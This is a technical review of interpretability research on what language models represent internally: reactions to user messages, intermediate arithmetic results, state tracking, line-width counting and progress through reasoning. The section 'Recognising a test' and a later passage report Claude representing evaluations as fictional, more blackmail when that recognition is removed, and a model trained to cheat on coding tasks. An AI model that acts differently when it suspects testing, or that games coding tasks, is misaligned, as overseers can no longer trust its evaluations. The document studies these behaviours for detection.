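In the ten danger prompts, the user innocently described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. The reaction words were "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic". In the nine bereavement prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The reaction words were "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". In seven other prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item from a category without revealing it yet, and the target word was the answer the model later gave.

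The researchers took the median rank of the reaction words across the workspace layers at every token. They then recorded the best rank in the user's message and the best rank in the model's response.

During the response, the words ranked at or near the top in both models, as expected, since both wrote similar replies. In the post-trained model, the words usually ranked at or near the top while it was still reading the user's message, whereas in the base model they typically did not appear until its own turn.

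This comparison helps to rule out simple word association as the explanation. The J-lens often shows words related to the text, and "grief" is closely related to a message about a death. But association alone should also raise "grief" in the base model, which is given the same message.

The researchers suggest that training explains this. A base model has to predict the user's next word, so its hidden states on the message have to represent what the user is saying. After post-training, the model no longer has to predict the user's words and can use those states to prepare its reply. Neel Nanda, writing in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), was impressed that a model can summarise a sentence at its full stop, for example by indicating grief.

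The danger and bereavement sets contain only messages that call for a reaction, so they can't be used to measure how often the same words appear when no reaction is needed. Post-training might have made the model represent danger too readily. If so, "warning" would also rank highly for a message from someone sanding new wood in a mask. The 1,000 mg message is evidence against this, but only a single example.

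### Recognising a test

Claude can also recognise that a situation is artificial. In the blackmail scenario, the readout for Sonnet 4.5 includes "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model has written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, Claude misbehaved in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. In the large majority of these runs, it still declined on ethical grounds.

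The researchers measured this recognition across many transcripts by scoring each position. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They then averaged this difference over the workspace layers. A score of 1 means the two words are typically about 2.7 times as probable as the unrelated ones.

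They compared the score with the results of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a hidden state in prose. They did this at the start of every assistant turn in a set of automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, about 94,000 positions in total. At 198 of these positions (0.2%), the NLA described the situation as a test although the model's output did not.

The researchers compared these 198 positions with 594 of the others. The J-lens score separated the two groups with an AUC (the AUROC measure used for protein features) of 0.853, so a flagged position outscored an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

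That is good agreement for a score based on two words, but the score would still produce many false alarms across the full set, where only 0.2% of positions are flagged. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the unflagged ones. In the sample of 792 positions, it would give 99 correct detections and 41 false alarms. Over all 94,000 positions, it would give the same 99 correct detections and about 6,500 false alarms.

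"False" here means only that the NLA output disagrees with the J-lens, and the NLA output sometimes includes made-up details. The two methods also read the same hidden states, so both could be wrong in the same way. For example, text that merely looks invented might raise "fictional" in the J-lens and make the NLA output mention a test.

Three further checks compare the score with something other than the NLA's verdicts:

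- Steering Opus 4.6 towards a direction for "test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluation prompts, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it on all six.
- Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use, while keeping the task the same, lowered the average score on all 11 sets tested. The drop was statistically significant on eight.
- Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions with Claude, and 10 scored higher than real conversations. The real sessions and conversations centred near 1, and the highest-scoring evaluations were two to three units above that.

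The rewritten prompts are the most useful of these checks because they remove the signs of artificiality but keep the task the same. The third check also shows a limit of the score, since six of the evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations. Claude may not have recognised them as tests, or it may have represented them in words other than "fictional" and "simulation".

"Fictional" can also appear when nobody is testing the model. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters. They also gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant drifts away from its usual character. In both settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. This did not happen when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, or when the base model read the same transcripts. A user who asks for a role-play would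 therefore probably raise the test-recognition score. The researchers mention a similar problem with conversations about novels, and suggest basing the score on more words and using a language model to filter out such cases.

### Chosen examples and counted sets

These cases differ greatly in how much evidence there is for each.

| Case | Amount of evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bug, face and planted search results | One illustrative prompt or transcript each | No matched text without the property |
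| Painkiller | One pair of messages | Other dose; base model |
| Danger, bereavement and withheld answers | 10, 9 and 7 prompts | Base model |
| Playing a character | 40 characters and 12 transcripts | Usual Claude persona; base model |
| Being tested | 792 positions; 16 evaluations | NLA verdicts; real use |

These single examples show that such readouts can occur, but not how often the lens misses a bug or shows "ERROR" for correct code. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misinterpreting the readouts. He sees the lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour.

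To calculate a false-positive rate, researchers would first have to decide which words count as a detection, how high in the list they must appear, and at which layers and positions. A message of 200 tokens read at 25 layers gives 5,000 lists. If a given word entered the top ten by accident in one list out of 10,000, and the lists were independent, it would appear at least once in 39% of such messages. Neighbouring lists are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but a reader who accepts any relevant word has many more chances of finding a match. The Anthropic researchers accordingly instructed an auditing agent to treat an idea as more credible if it appears at several layers or nearby positions.

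The rule must then be applied to texts that lack the property but are otherwise similar. For the search results, suitable controls would be genuine news reports that are equally critical of Anthropic. They must not contain the detection words either. In a related experiment, naming a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the readout in most trials, even without an instruction to think about it.

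Researchers also need a way to tell which texts have the property without using the lens. This is easy for a bug, because a programmer can confirm it by running the code. It is much harder to tell whether a model has recognised a test, because a transcript can be a test without the model recognising it as one.

The Anthropic researchers came closer to such a measurement with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They chose a fixed list of deception words, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly", and counted how often these words appeared in the top ten at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. They appeared often in this model and almost never in an otherwise similar model without that training.

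However, the signal was already substantial before reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when the model had only been trained on documents describing ways to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect a learned association between coding and cheating rather than an intention to deceive. Forty requests are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 7% per request at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a false alarm.

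## Intermediate results inside a single prediction

A readout such as "ERROR" or "fictional" is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised. Arithmetic is easier to check because researchers can work out the intermediate values of a sum in advance, look for them in the model's layers, and calculate how changing one of them should change the answer.

### Why depth orders a calculation

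When a model has to answer in the next token, it cannot write out intermediate steps, so it must do all the work in one pass through its layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the hidden states at the current and previous positions. A step that needs another step's result must therefore happen in a later layer, while independent steps can happen in the same layer.

For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the usual method gives 21, then 42, then 49. A model could instead double 4 and 17 separately and add 8, 34 and 7, without ever computing 21. Finding 21, 42 and 49 in that order inside the model is therefore evidence that it used the usual method.

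*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tracks the three values, 21, 42 and 49, in Claude Opus 4.5 at the last token of the prompt. None of them appears in the first third of the layers. All three rise together in the J-lens ranking in the early workspace layers, then separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. The value 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the last layers. The layer numbers are on a 0 to 100 scale and the paper reads only 25 layers, so a gap of eight is about two readings.

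A number's rising rank is not enough to show that the model has computed it, because other numbers rise too. Many numbers may become more likely once the model expects a number.

To check the order without the J-lens, the Anthropic researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a hidden state with activations from other prompts. For example, to change the 21 to 30, they would average the hidden states over many prompts in which the bracket comes to 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it comes to 21, and add the difference to the state at a single layer. If later layers use this value, the answer should move from 49 towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

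Patching the first value, 21, changed the answer only at around layer 71. Patching the second value worked at around layer 79, and patching the final value worked only in the last few layers. These depths match the J-lens readout. Patching 21 probably fails at later layers because the model has already doubled it. At earlier layers, the model may not yet have calculated the value in brackets, so the two averages would not differ in a way that later layers use.

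### Swapping the numbers and the operation

The same researchers examined how the steps in this sum connect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each hidden state into a few J-lens vectors and a remainder, and used slopes to estimate how much each part contributed to the vectors in the next layer. They then tested the suggested connections with swaps at every token position in the upper half of the layers.

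| Concept replaced | Replacement | Implied answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 7 | another number | 42 plus that number | The implied answer rises, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 | another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

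The number 63 leads to 70 in one place and to 133 in another. A fixed association between 63 and a single answer would not produce both results, so later layers must be calculating with 63.

The model seems to have merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation, "doubled", before applying it, though that word does not appear in the prompt. The 2 never shows up as its own J-lens vector.

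The J-lens also misses most of the first addition. The model must use the 4 and the 17 to get 21, but swapping their J-lens vectors makes almost no difference, so it apparently reads them from other parts of the hidden state. Most of the influence on the final answer also passed through the remainders. The swaps therefore support the order of the steps, but the J-lens misses much of the calculation.

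Small numbers were also a problem in a related test. When the researchers swapped one number word for another in prompts about simple number relations, the answer changed as intended in none of 48 trials at normal strength. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a small number doesn't align with the J-lens vector for that number's name.

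### A sum done while copying a sentence

A model can also do a calculation unrelated to the text it is writing. Anthropic researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crookedly hung painting. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven" in later layers.

Neither "nine" nor "seven" is in the prompt or the output, so both are unwritten concepts. The evidence that "nine" led to "seven" is weaker than in the previous example. They appear in the expected order, but showing that "seven" depends on "nine" would require replacing "nine" with another number and finding that "seven" changes accordingly.

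The silent sum also competes with other tasks. When the model had only a sum to do, the answer entered the top five somewhere in its response in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits. The two tasks mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". At tokens where one task was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from trials in which the model did each task alone.

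### The animal that spins webs

Factual questions can also have intermediate results. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model can first identify the animal and then recall its number of legs. This would explain why the J-lens shows "spider", and why swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". There would be no reason to expect "6" if the swap had merely damaged the hidden state. The new answer suggests that later layers look up the number of legs for whichever animal the state represents.

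The intermediate result can be in a different language from the prompt and the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

To see how often such swaps work, the researchers wrote 50 factual prompts with a known intermediate step. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement from the same category, such as another animal. They counted the swap as a success if the model's top prediction became the answer that follows from the replacement.

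| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

With only 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 67% for Haiku and from about 56 to 81% for the other two models. The test is too small to establish that larger models rely more on these representations. It does show that the spider example is not a rare exception, because one particular new answer is very unlikely to become the top prediction among many thousands of tokens by accident.

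The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have reached those answers without using the intermediate concept, or the swap may have been too weak or inaccurate to replace it.

### Does "spider" already contain the 8?

The successful swaps have another possible explanation. Spiders are associated with the number eight, so the J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then insert some of the new answer directly, without the model needing to look anything up.

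To test whether the animal swap worked only through a hidden answer component, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", or the answers, "8" and "6", at different depths. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier across the prompts, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and works out the answer from it later.

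The comparison covers only the trials where the swap succeeded, and it does not rule out some overlap between "spider" and "8". But overlap alone cannot easily explain the swaps of 63 in the arithmetic example, or another test in which the researchers replaced "France" with "China". That same edit changed the model's answer for the capital, the language or the continent, depending on which the prompt asked for. If the vector worked by carrying the answer, it would have to carry all three answers and somehow supply the right one.

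### When the answer appears first

Other work has found both orderly and disorderly sequences of intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the logit lens to models solving systems of equations. When the models answered at once, the operands appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, all at the answer position, as in Claude's arithmetic. When the models were given a row of meaningless dots to process before answering, the intermediate values spread out across the dots but kept the same order by depth. When the models wrote out their working, each value appeared just before the token where they wrote it.

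*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the answer to a question with several factual steps can often be decoded at the same layer as the intermediate facts, or at an earlier one. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer could be decoded at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact could be decoded at the token naming the question's subject.

An answer cannot depend on a fact that the model has not yet computed. When the answer appears in an earlier layer than the intermediate fact, the model may have used a shortcut, such as a direct association between the subject and the answer. It may instead have represented the fact earlier in a form that the decoding method missed, or the early answer may have been only a guess that later layers confirmed. Layer order alone does not distinguish these possibilities, which is why the patching and timing tests on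 Claude matter.

### Running totals in long additions

Researchers looked for hidden intermediate results before the J-lens existed. In *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues studied long additions that models answer without writing out the steps. In "13 + 24 + 41 =", for example, the running total at the second plus sign is 37, which does not appear in the prompt.

Researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to pick the running total of an addition from ten possible values. In the layers after the first ten, the best probe accuracy was 100% at the second plus sign, 99% at the third, 74% at the fourth and 62% at the fifth. It fell to 37% at the equals sign, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. The stored totals seem to become less precise as the sum gets longer, which may be one reason models make mistakes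 on long additions.

In the first ten layers, unlike the later ones, the probe's best accuracy fell only from 92% at the second plus sign to 75% at the equals sign. When the prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", the probe's accuracy stayed the same in these early layers but fell sharply in the later ones. The model apparently processes the numbers in its early layers whatever the task, and keeps the total in later layers mainly when the task requires it.

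But a probe can succeed on this task even if the model hasn't added anything. If a state stores 13 and 24 as strengths along two directions, even a linear probe can add them up itself. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model relies on information stored at the plus signs. They stopped every token after the first plus sign from attending directly to the first number, so those tokens could get information about it only through that sign. Qwen-72B still got a fair share of one-digit additions right, but far fewer than usual. The test shows that a plus sign can pass on information about an earlier number, but not that the model passes on a total, since only one number comes before the first plus sign.

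For the sum a + b + c + d, Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaked first for c + d, then for b + c + d, and then for the whole sum. They conclude that the model adds one number at a time, because combining a + b with c + d would not require b + c + d. The order is surprising, since a person reading from left to right would start with a + b.

Training a model to keep running totals can also help it calculate. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a two-layer model failed to learn multiplication until researchers also trained it so that simple probes could read running sums from its hidden states.

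### Shuffling cups in a tree

Rearranging objects is a stricter test of how a model tracks a changing situation than addition is, because the order of the moves matters. Addition reveals little about this because it gives the same result in any order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a rearrangement task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* to compare step-by-step tracking with a method that combines moves in a tree.

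Take three cups in the order ABC and make four moves: swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A person would probably update the arrangement after every move:

$$ABC \to BAC \to BCA \to ACB \to CAB$$

A transformer can instead combine neighbouring moves before it knows where the cups are. The first two moves together put the first cup at the end, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into BCA and then into CAB, the correct answer, so the method needs only two rounds of combining. The table shows what a model using this method would hold at each move.

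| Position in the text | Before combining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Swap places 1 and 2 | BAC | BAC |
| Move 2 | Swap places 2 and 3 | BCA after both moves | BCA |
| Move 3 | Swap places 1 and 3 | Effect of moves 2 and 3: first cup to the end | ACB |
| Move 4 | Swap places 1 and 2 | Effect of moves 3 and 4: first cup to the end | CAB |

The arrangements after three and four moves become available in the same round, so a readout would not show ACB before CAB. At move 4, the intermediate result is an instruction for rearranging the cups, so a probe trained to find their current arrangement would miss it.

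In general, if $a_t$ is the move at position $t$, the state after $\ell$ rounds holds the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ moves, or of all the moves so far if there are fewer:

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t$$

Each round doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need only seven rounds. Adding one move per layer would take about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M, the small open model Li and colleagues mainly used, has 12.

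### What trained models do with a shuffle

Li and colleagues trained models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 moves. To find out which method a model had learned, they changed the first move and then restored the original hidden states from the start of the sequence up to some position, one layer at a time. At deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to bring back the original answer. The share of arrangements that a probe could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Both results fit the tree method rather than step-by-step tracking.

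Some models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. In the cup example, four swaps is even, so the only possible final arrangements are ABC, BCA and CAB. These models worked out parity in early layers, then used a tree-like process to choose among the remaining arrangements. Other models used only the tree-like process, and in those shown in the study, parity was not linearly readable at any layer. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method the same architecture learned. A missing intermediate result may therefore mean only that the model solves the task in a different way.

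Li and colleagues caution that their test results are consistent with these methods but do not prove the exact mechanism. They also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that small transformers can learn to track only part of the state. One model was trained to track the order of four objects as they were rearranged, with 24 orders possible. Even after five million training updates, it reliably gave the exact order for only the first nine moves. Later in the sequence, it still got parity right 99.67% of the time. Parity leaves 12 possible orders, and when the model got parity right, it chose the correct order 8.28% of the time, close to the one in 12 expected from guessing. A probe for parity would therefore score highly on this model even where the model no longer tracked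 the exact order.

Pretrained models may not build up the state at all. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes and instructions to add, remove or move them, then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. For objects mentioned in the text, probes that predicted their location among all the boxes stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance was about 12%. The box's earlier contents also did not appear at earlier layers than its final contents.

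Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel, only after identifying which box matters. They suspect this differs from the tree because the text names the objects, so the model can find them again instead of tracking them. This strategy has weaknesses. For example, when an object is removed from a box, the model marks it with a signal that suppresses the object's name in general, not just for that box, which leads to predictable mistakes.

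Depth also limits how long a shuffle a model can follow in a single prediction. In the tree, doubling the number of moves requires one more layer, and a model has a fixed number of layers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a more general result that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over unlimited lengths in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in principle, because each step gives the model another pass through its layers, but long shuffles are still difficult in practice. The same study tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. By reasoning alone, three models solved all five, and five models solved at most one.

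## Keeping track of position in a longer task

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more passes through its layers, but it then has to keep its place from one token to the next. To represent that a task is half done, a model needs both the amount completed and the total. When it counts to five, it can read the total from the request. When it breaks lines at a fixed width, the total is the line width, which it has to work out from earlier lines. When it reasons about a mathematics problem, it can only estimate how long the reasoning will be.

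### The count to five

In the counting example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the full prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply". As it writes the five numbers, the J-lens readout includes "counting", which identifies the task, and "halfway" and "done", which track progress through it. The text of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not match these words to particular numbers, but an interactive chart plots their ranks token by token. If the words track progress, "halfway" should rank highest around "Three", and "done" at "Five" or just after it.

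This result comes from a single prompt, and association could explain much of it. "Three" is the middle of a familiar sequence, and "five" is a common place to stop. "Done" could also reflect a prediction that the reply is about to end. The instruction to introspect may also have affected the result, because in an earlier example, asking about a part of speech was enough to bring "adjective" into the readout.

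Changing the target number would help distinguish tracking progress from associating particular numbers with "halfway" or "done". In a count to ten, "Three" is only 30% of the way, so "halfway" should move to "Five" and "done" to "Ten". A count from six to ten would keep the five steps but replace every number, so "halfway" should move to "Eight". Researchers could also ask for five fruits, so that the reply contains no numbers.

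An interrupted count would be a stricter test. If the user stops Claude after "Three" and raises the target from five to ten, "halfway" should fade and then return at "Five". If the user instead says that three is enough, "done" should appear early. Each version would need many prompts, as well as controls such as a telephone number, which has the same digits but no count to finish.

### Counting characters along a curve

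There is much more evidence about how a model counts characters. In text with a fixed line width, each line ends before the next word would cross the limit. To continue the text, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens instead of characters. Claude receives "crookedly" as "cr", "ook" and "edly", so it has to add 2, 3 and 4 to its count.

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of its position. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running count, which it represents as a position along a curve in several dimensions. Each feature covers a different stretch of the curve, so it is active only for a limited range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

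A curve has an advantage over a straight line here. If the count were the strength of a single direction, any linear reading of it would rise or fall steadily, and none could peak at 40. Suppose instead that each character moves the count 3 degrees around a circle. The inner product between the vectors for a count $c$ and for 40 is then

$$\cos\big(3^\circ \times (c - 40)\big)$$

The reading from the first circle is highest at a count of 40 but falls slowly, to 0.99 at 37. The reading from a second circle, with 12 degrees per character, falls faster, to 0.81 at 37, but returns to 1 at 10, a full turn earlier. The average of the two readings is 1 at 40, 0.90 at 37 and 0.5 at 10. Using more dimensions lets a model separate nearby counts without confusing distant ones. This can work even if Claude's curve isn't made of exact circles.

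The model must also compare the count with the line width, which it does using attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Gurnee and colleagues found that some heads "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. On the first circle, turning every count forward by 9 degrees moves 37 to where 40 was. A head that compares the turned count with the width then responds most strongly when three characters remain. The same turn works for other widths, so with 60-character lines the head responds most strongly at 57.

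The last step is to decide whether the next word fits. The model represents its estimates of the characters remaining and the next word's length at right angles, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. For example, a word that needs 4 characters, including its space, does not fit when 3 remain, but a word that needs 2 fits when 5 remain. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the state would contain only their sum, which is 7 each time, and the model could not distinguish the two cases.

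Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by editing the hidden states. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* examines how such a counter develops in a small transformer trained on synthetic text with a fixed line width. Early in training, ablating the dimensions that later hold the count had no effect. The model began to predict line breaks accurately at about the time an ordered curve for the count appeared, and from then on the same ablation did more and more damage. This timing supports the view that the curve is part of the computation and not a by-product of reading text.

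*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It found sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rises and then falls as the line gets longer. Automatic labels for these features often left out their role in counting, so a researcher who searched the labels for "line position" could overlook a counter that the model has.

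The J-lens can also show a character count if Claude is prompted to keep one. The J-lens researchers told Claude to silently count the characters in each line, and took a reading at the line break after a 40-character line. The early layers showed "lines", "sentence" and "length", and the middle layers showed "forty". Other candidates included 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

We would expect the nearby values 39 and 41 to appear if close counts have similar vectors. "Thirty" and "fifty" are ten characters away, so they may appear more because they are similar to "forty" as words. This silent count was also unreliable. In Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction. Without any instruction to count, the correct number almost never appeared, even though models can wrap lines without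 being asked for a number. We discuss this difference in a later section.

### A direction for progress through reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace of working before they answer, and the length of that trace is not given in the prompt. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for an internal estimate of progress in two open models from DeepSeek, based on Qwen-32B and Llama-8B. They sampled 30 problems each from the mathematics collections MATH-500 and GSM8K. They had each model answer every problem five times and recorded the last layer's hidden state at each token of the trace.

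They labelled token $j$ in a trace of $N$ tokens with the fraction $j/N$, then fitted a vector $\theta$ to minimise the squared error over all the training traces:

$$\sum_{\text{traces}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\theta \cdot h_j - \frac{j}{N}\right)^2$$

The inner product $\theta \cdot h_j$ is the estimated progress. All five answers to a problem went into the same set, either training or test, so the regression could not do well on the test set by fitting details of problems in the training set.

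The estimates followed the true fraction on new problems, for both short and long traces. They also worked on a test problem under four prompts, ranging from a request for a slow, detailed explanation to one for a quick, concise explanation. A small non-linear network did no better than the single direction, but a recurrent network, which combines the current state with earlier ones, did. The recurrent network still worked on GSM8K after training only on MATH-500.

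### Is it progress or only position?

A model can easily represent a token's position in a trace, and position rises with $j/N$, but it doesn't determine that fraction when traces differ in length. Token 50 is 25% of the way through a 200-token trace and about 6% of the way through an 800-token one. A probe that could read only position would have to give the same estimate for both. Its best compromise, about 16%, would be off by roughly 9 percentage points each time.

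If a probe gets both right, it must be using something besides position, but that could be as simple as the expected length. A model might represent from the prompt that the first problem is easy and the second hard. Dividing 50 by expected lengths of 200 and 800 then gives the right fractions, without any information about how the reasoning is going.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem is a better test because the prompt is the same for each. If one attempt takes 200 tokens and another takes 800, both have the same position and the same length expected from the prompt at token 50, so neither measure can be used to tell them apart. The hidden states may not distinguish them either, since the choice that makes one attempt longer may come later. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* measured this uncertainty by restarting models from the same partial trace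 and comparing the lengths of the continuations. Of the three models tested, Qwen3-4B had the least variation in length, so its progress labels were the most stable.

The same paper's probes, which sort hidden states into tenths of a trace, did best on Qwen3-4B, with 35.9% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had kept out of training, accuracy fell to 21.2%. For DeepScaleR, a smaller model that specialises in mathematics, it fell from about 31% to 13%. These drops suggest that much of what the probes learned depended on typical positions and lengths.

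Eisenstadt and colleagues compared their regression with more flexible models but not with a guess based on position and expected length. In one trace, however, a model solved a counting problem and then began to solve it again by another method at token 665, and the predicted progress dropped. Such a guess cannot explain the drop, because position never falls and an expected length fixed at the prompt does not change. The estimate must therefore have responded to the text of the trace.

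The direction may represent the kind of step the model is writing, such as setting up or wrapping up, rather than a measured distance to the end. On average, the estimate fell at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" and rose at "right", "so" and "okay". A second attempt also tends to resemble the start of a trace, because the model goes back to the problem and sets up a method. The kind of step would still be useful information about progress, though coarse.

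The remaining-token probe by Merzouk and colleagues is more direct evidence against the expected-length explanation, because it predicted the number of remaining tokens more accurately than a countdown from an estimate fixed at the end of the prompt.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction* also fine-tuned models to write their progress as a percentage at intervals while reasoning. During training, the researchers hid some of the earlier percentages so that the model could not rely on continuing the pattern. The most accurate version of Qwen3-4B was off by 16 percentage points on average on mathematics problems, which was better than estimates based on position and typical length. Always answering 50% would be off by about 25 points if the reports were evenly spaced.

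The fine-tuned model's estimates were about as accurate on a set of difficult logic and spatial puzzles, where the models' accuracy was close to chance. So a model can estimate how much of its reasoning remains even when that reasoning is leading to a wrong answer.

### Steering a model towards the end

Eisenstadt and colleagues tested whether the progress direction affects behaviour by adding $\alpha\theta$ to the last layer's state at each step. This raises the estimated progress by $\alpha \lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of $\theta$. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the traces shorter. In one example, the Qwen-based model found the ninth Fibonacci number in 293 tokens instead of 1,872 and skipped several rounds of checking.

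The researchers then stopped the models at various token limits and counted the correct answers. These are the results for the Qwen-based model, with a prompt that asks for brief reasoning as a comparison.

| Problems | Token limit | No steering | Steering with α = 100 | Prompt for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 from MATH-500 | 512 | 36 | 100 | 53 |
| 420 from MATH-500 | 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 211 |
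| 420 from MATH-500 | 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 316 |
| 300 from GSM8K | 256 | 12 | 36 | 16 |
| 300 from GSM8K | 512 | 221 | 245 | 224 |
| 300 from GSM8K | 1,024 | 285 | 285 | 285 |

Steering helps most when the token limit would otherwise cut the model off before it answers, and the benefit mostly disappears at higher limits. Eisenstadt and colleagues' counts for MATH-500 show a higher error rate with steering at those limits, although they report no increase. At 2,048 tokens, 2 of the 280 answers were wrong without steering, compared with 12 of 296 with it. For the Llama-based model at the same limit, the number of correct answers fell from 112 to 102 with steering.

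They conclude that the direction is an active control signal in the model's computation. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because the edit comes after all the attention layers and so cannot affect how the middle layers track progress. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, adding $\alpha\theta$ to the last state shifts each token's score by an amount that is the same at every step. If this raises the scores of words that conclude an argument and lowers the score of "wait", the trace will get shorter whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress.

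Editing earlier parts of the model can test this better. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues studied Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen on arithmetic tasks and found that the hidden states trace a helix that makes one revolution over a whole chain of reasoning. When they ablated the attention heads most responsible for this pattern, the models wrote longer outputs. Changing the speed of movement along the helix also changed the output length, and accuracy was highest at 0.85 times the normal speed.

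Without these interventions, one revolution per chain would be weak evidence. The frequency analysis covers the whole chain, so the lowest frequency it can detect is one cycle per chain, and any slow drift from beginning to end would show up mostly at that frequency. The interventions make it more likely that the pattern matters, but they do not isolate progress. Replacing the natural path with a perfectly regular helix made the models' reasoning collapse, which Rufail and colleagues take as a sign that the same dimensions also carry information about numbers. Ablating the heads might therefore lengthen outputs partly by disrupting the arithmetic.

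### What a model represents about the rest of its answer

A useful estimate of progress requires some expectation of what remains. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's hidden states for the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes could predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, and features of the content, such as which character the model would choose for a story and which option it would finally choose in a multiple-choice question.

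Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight in longer reasoning. They trained small adapters on the internal states of Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to reason, and tested the adapters on 12 kinds of task. On most of these tasks, the total length of a reasoning trace was hard to predict at its start.

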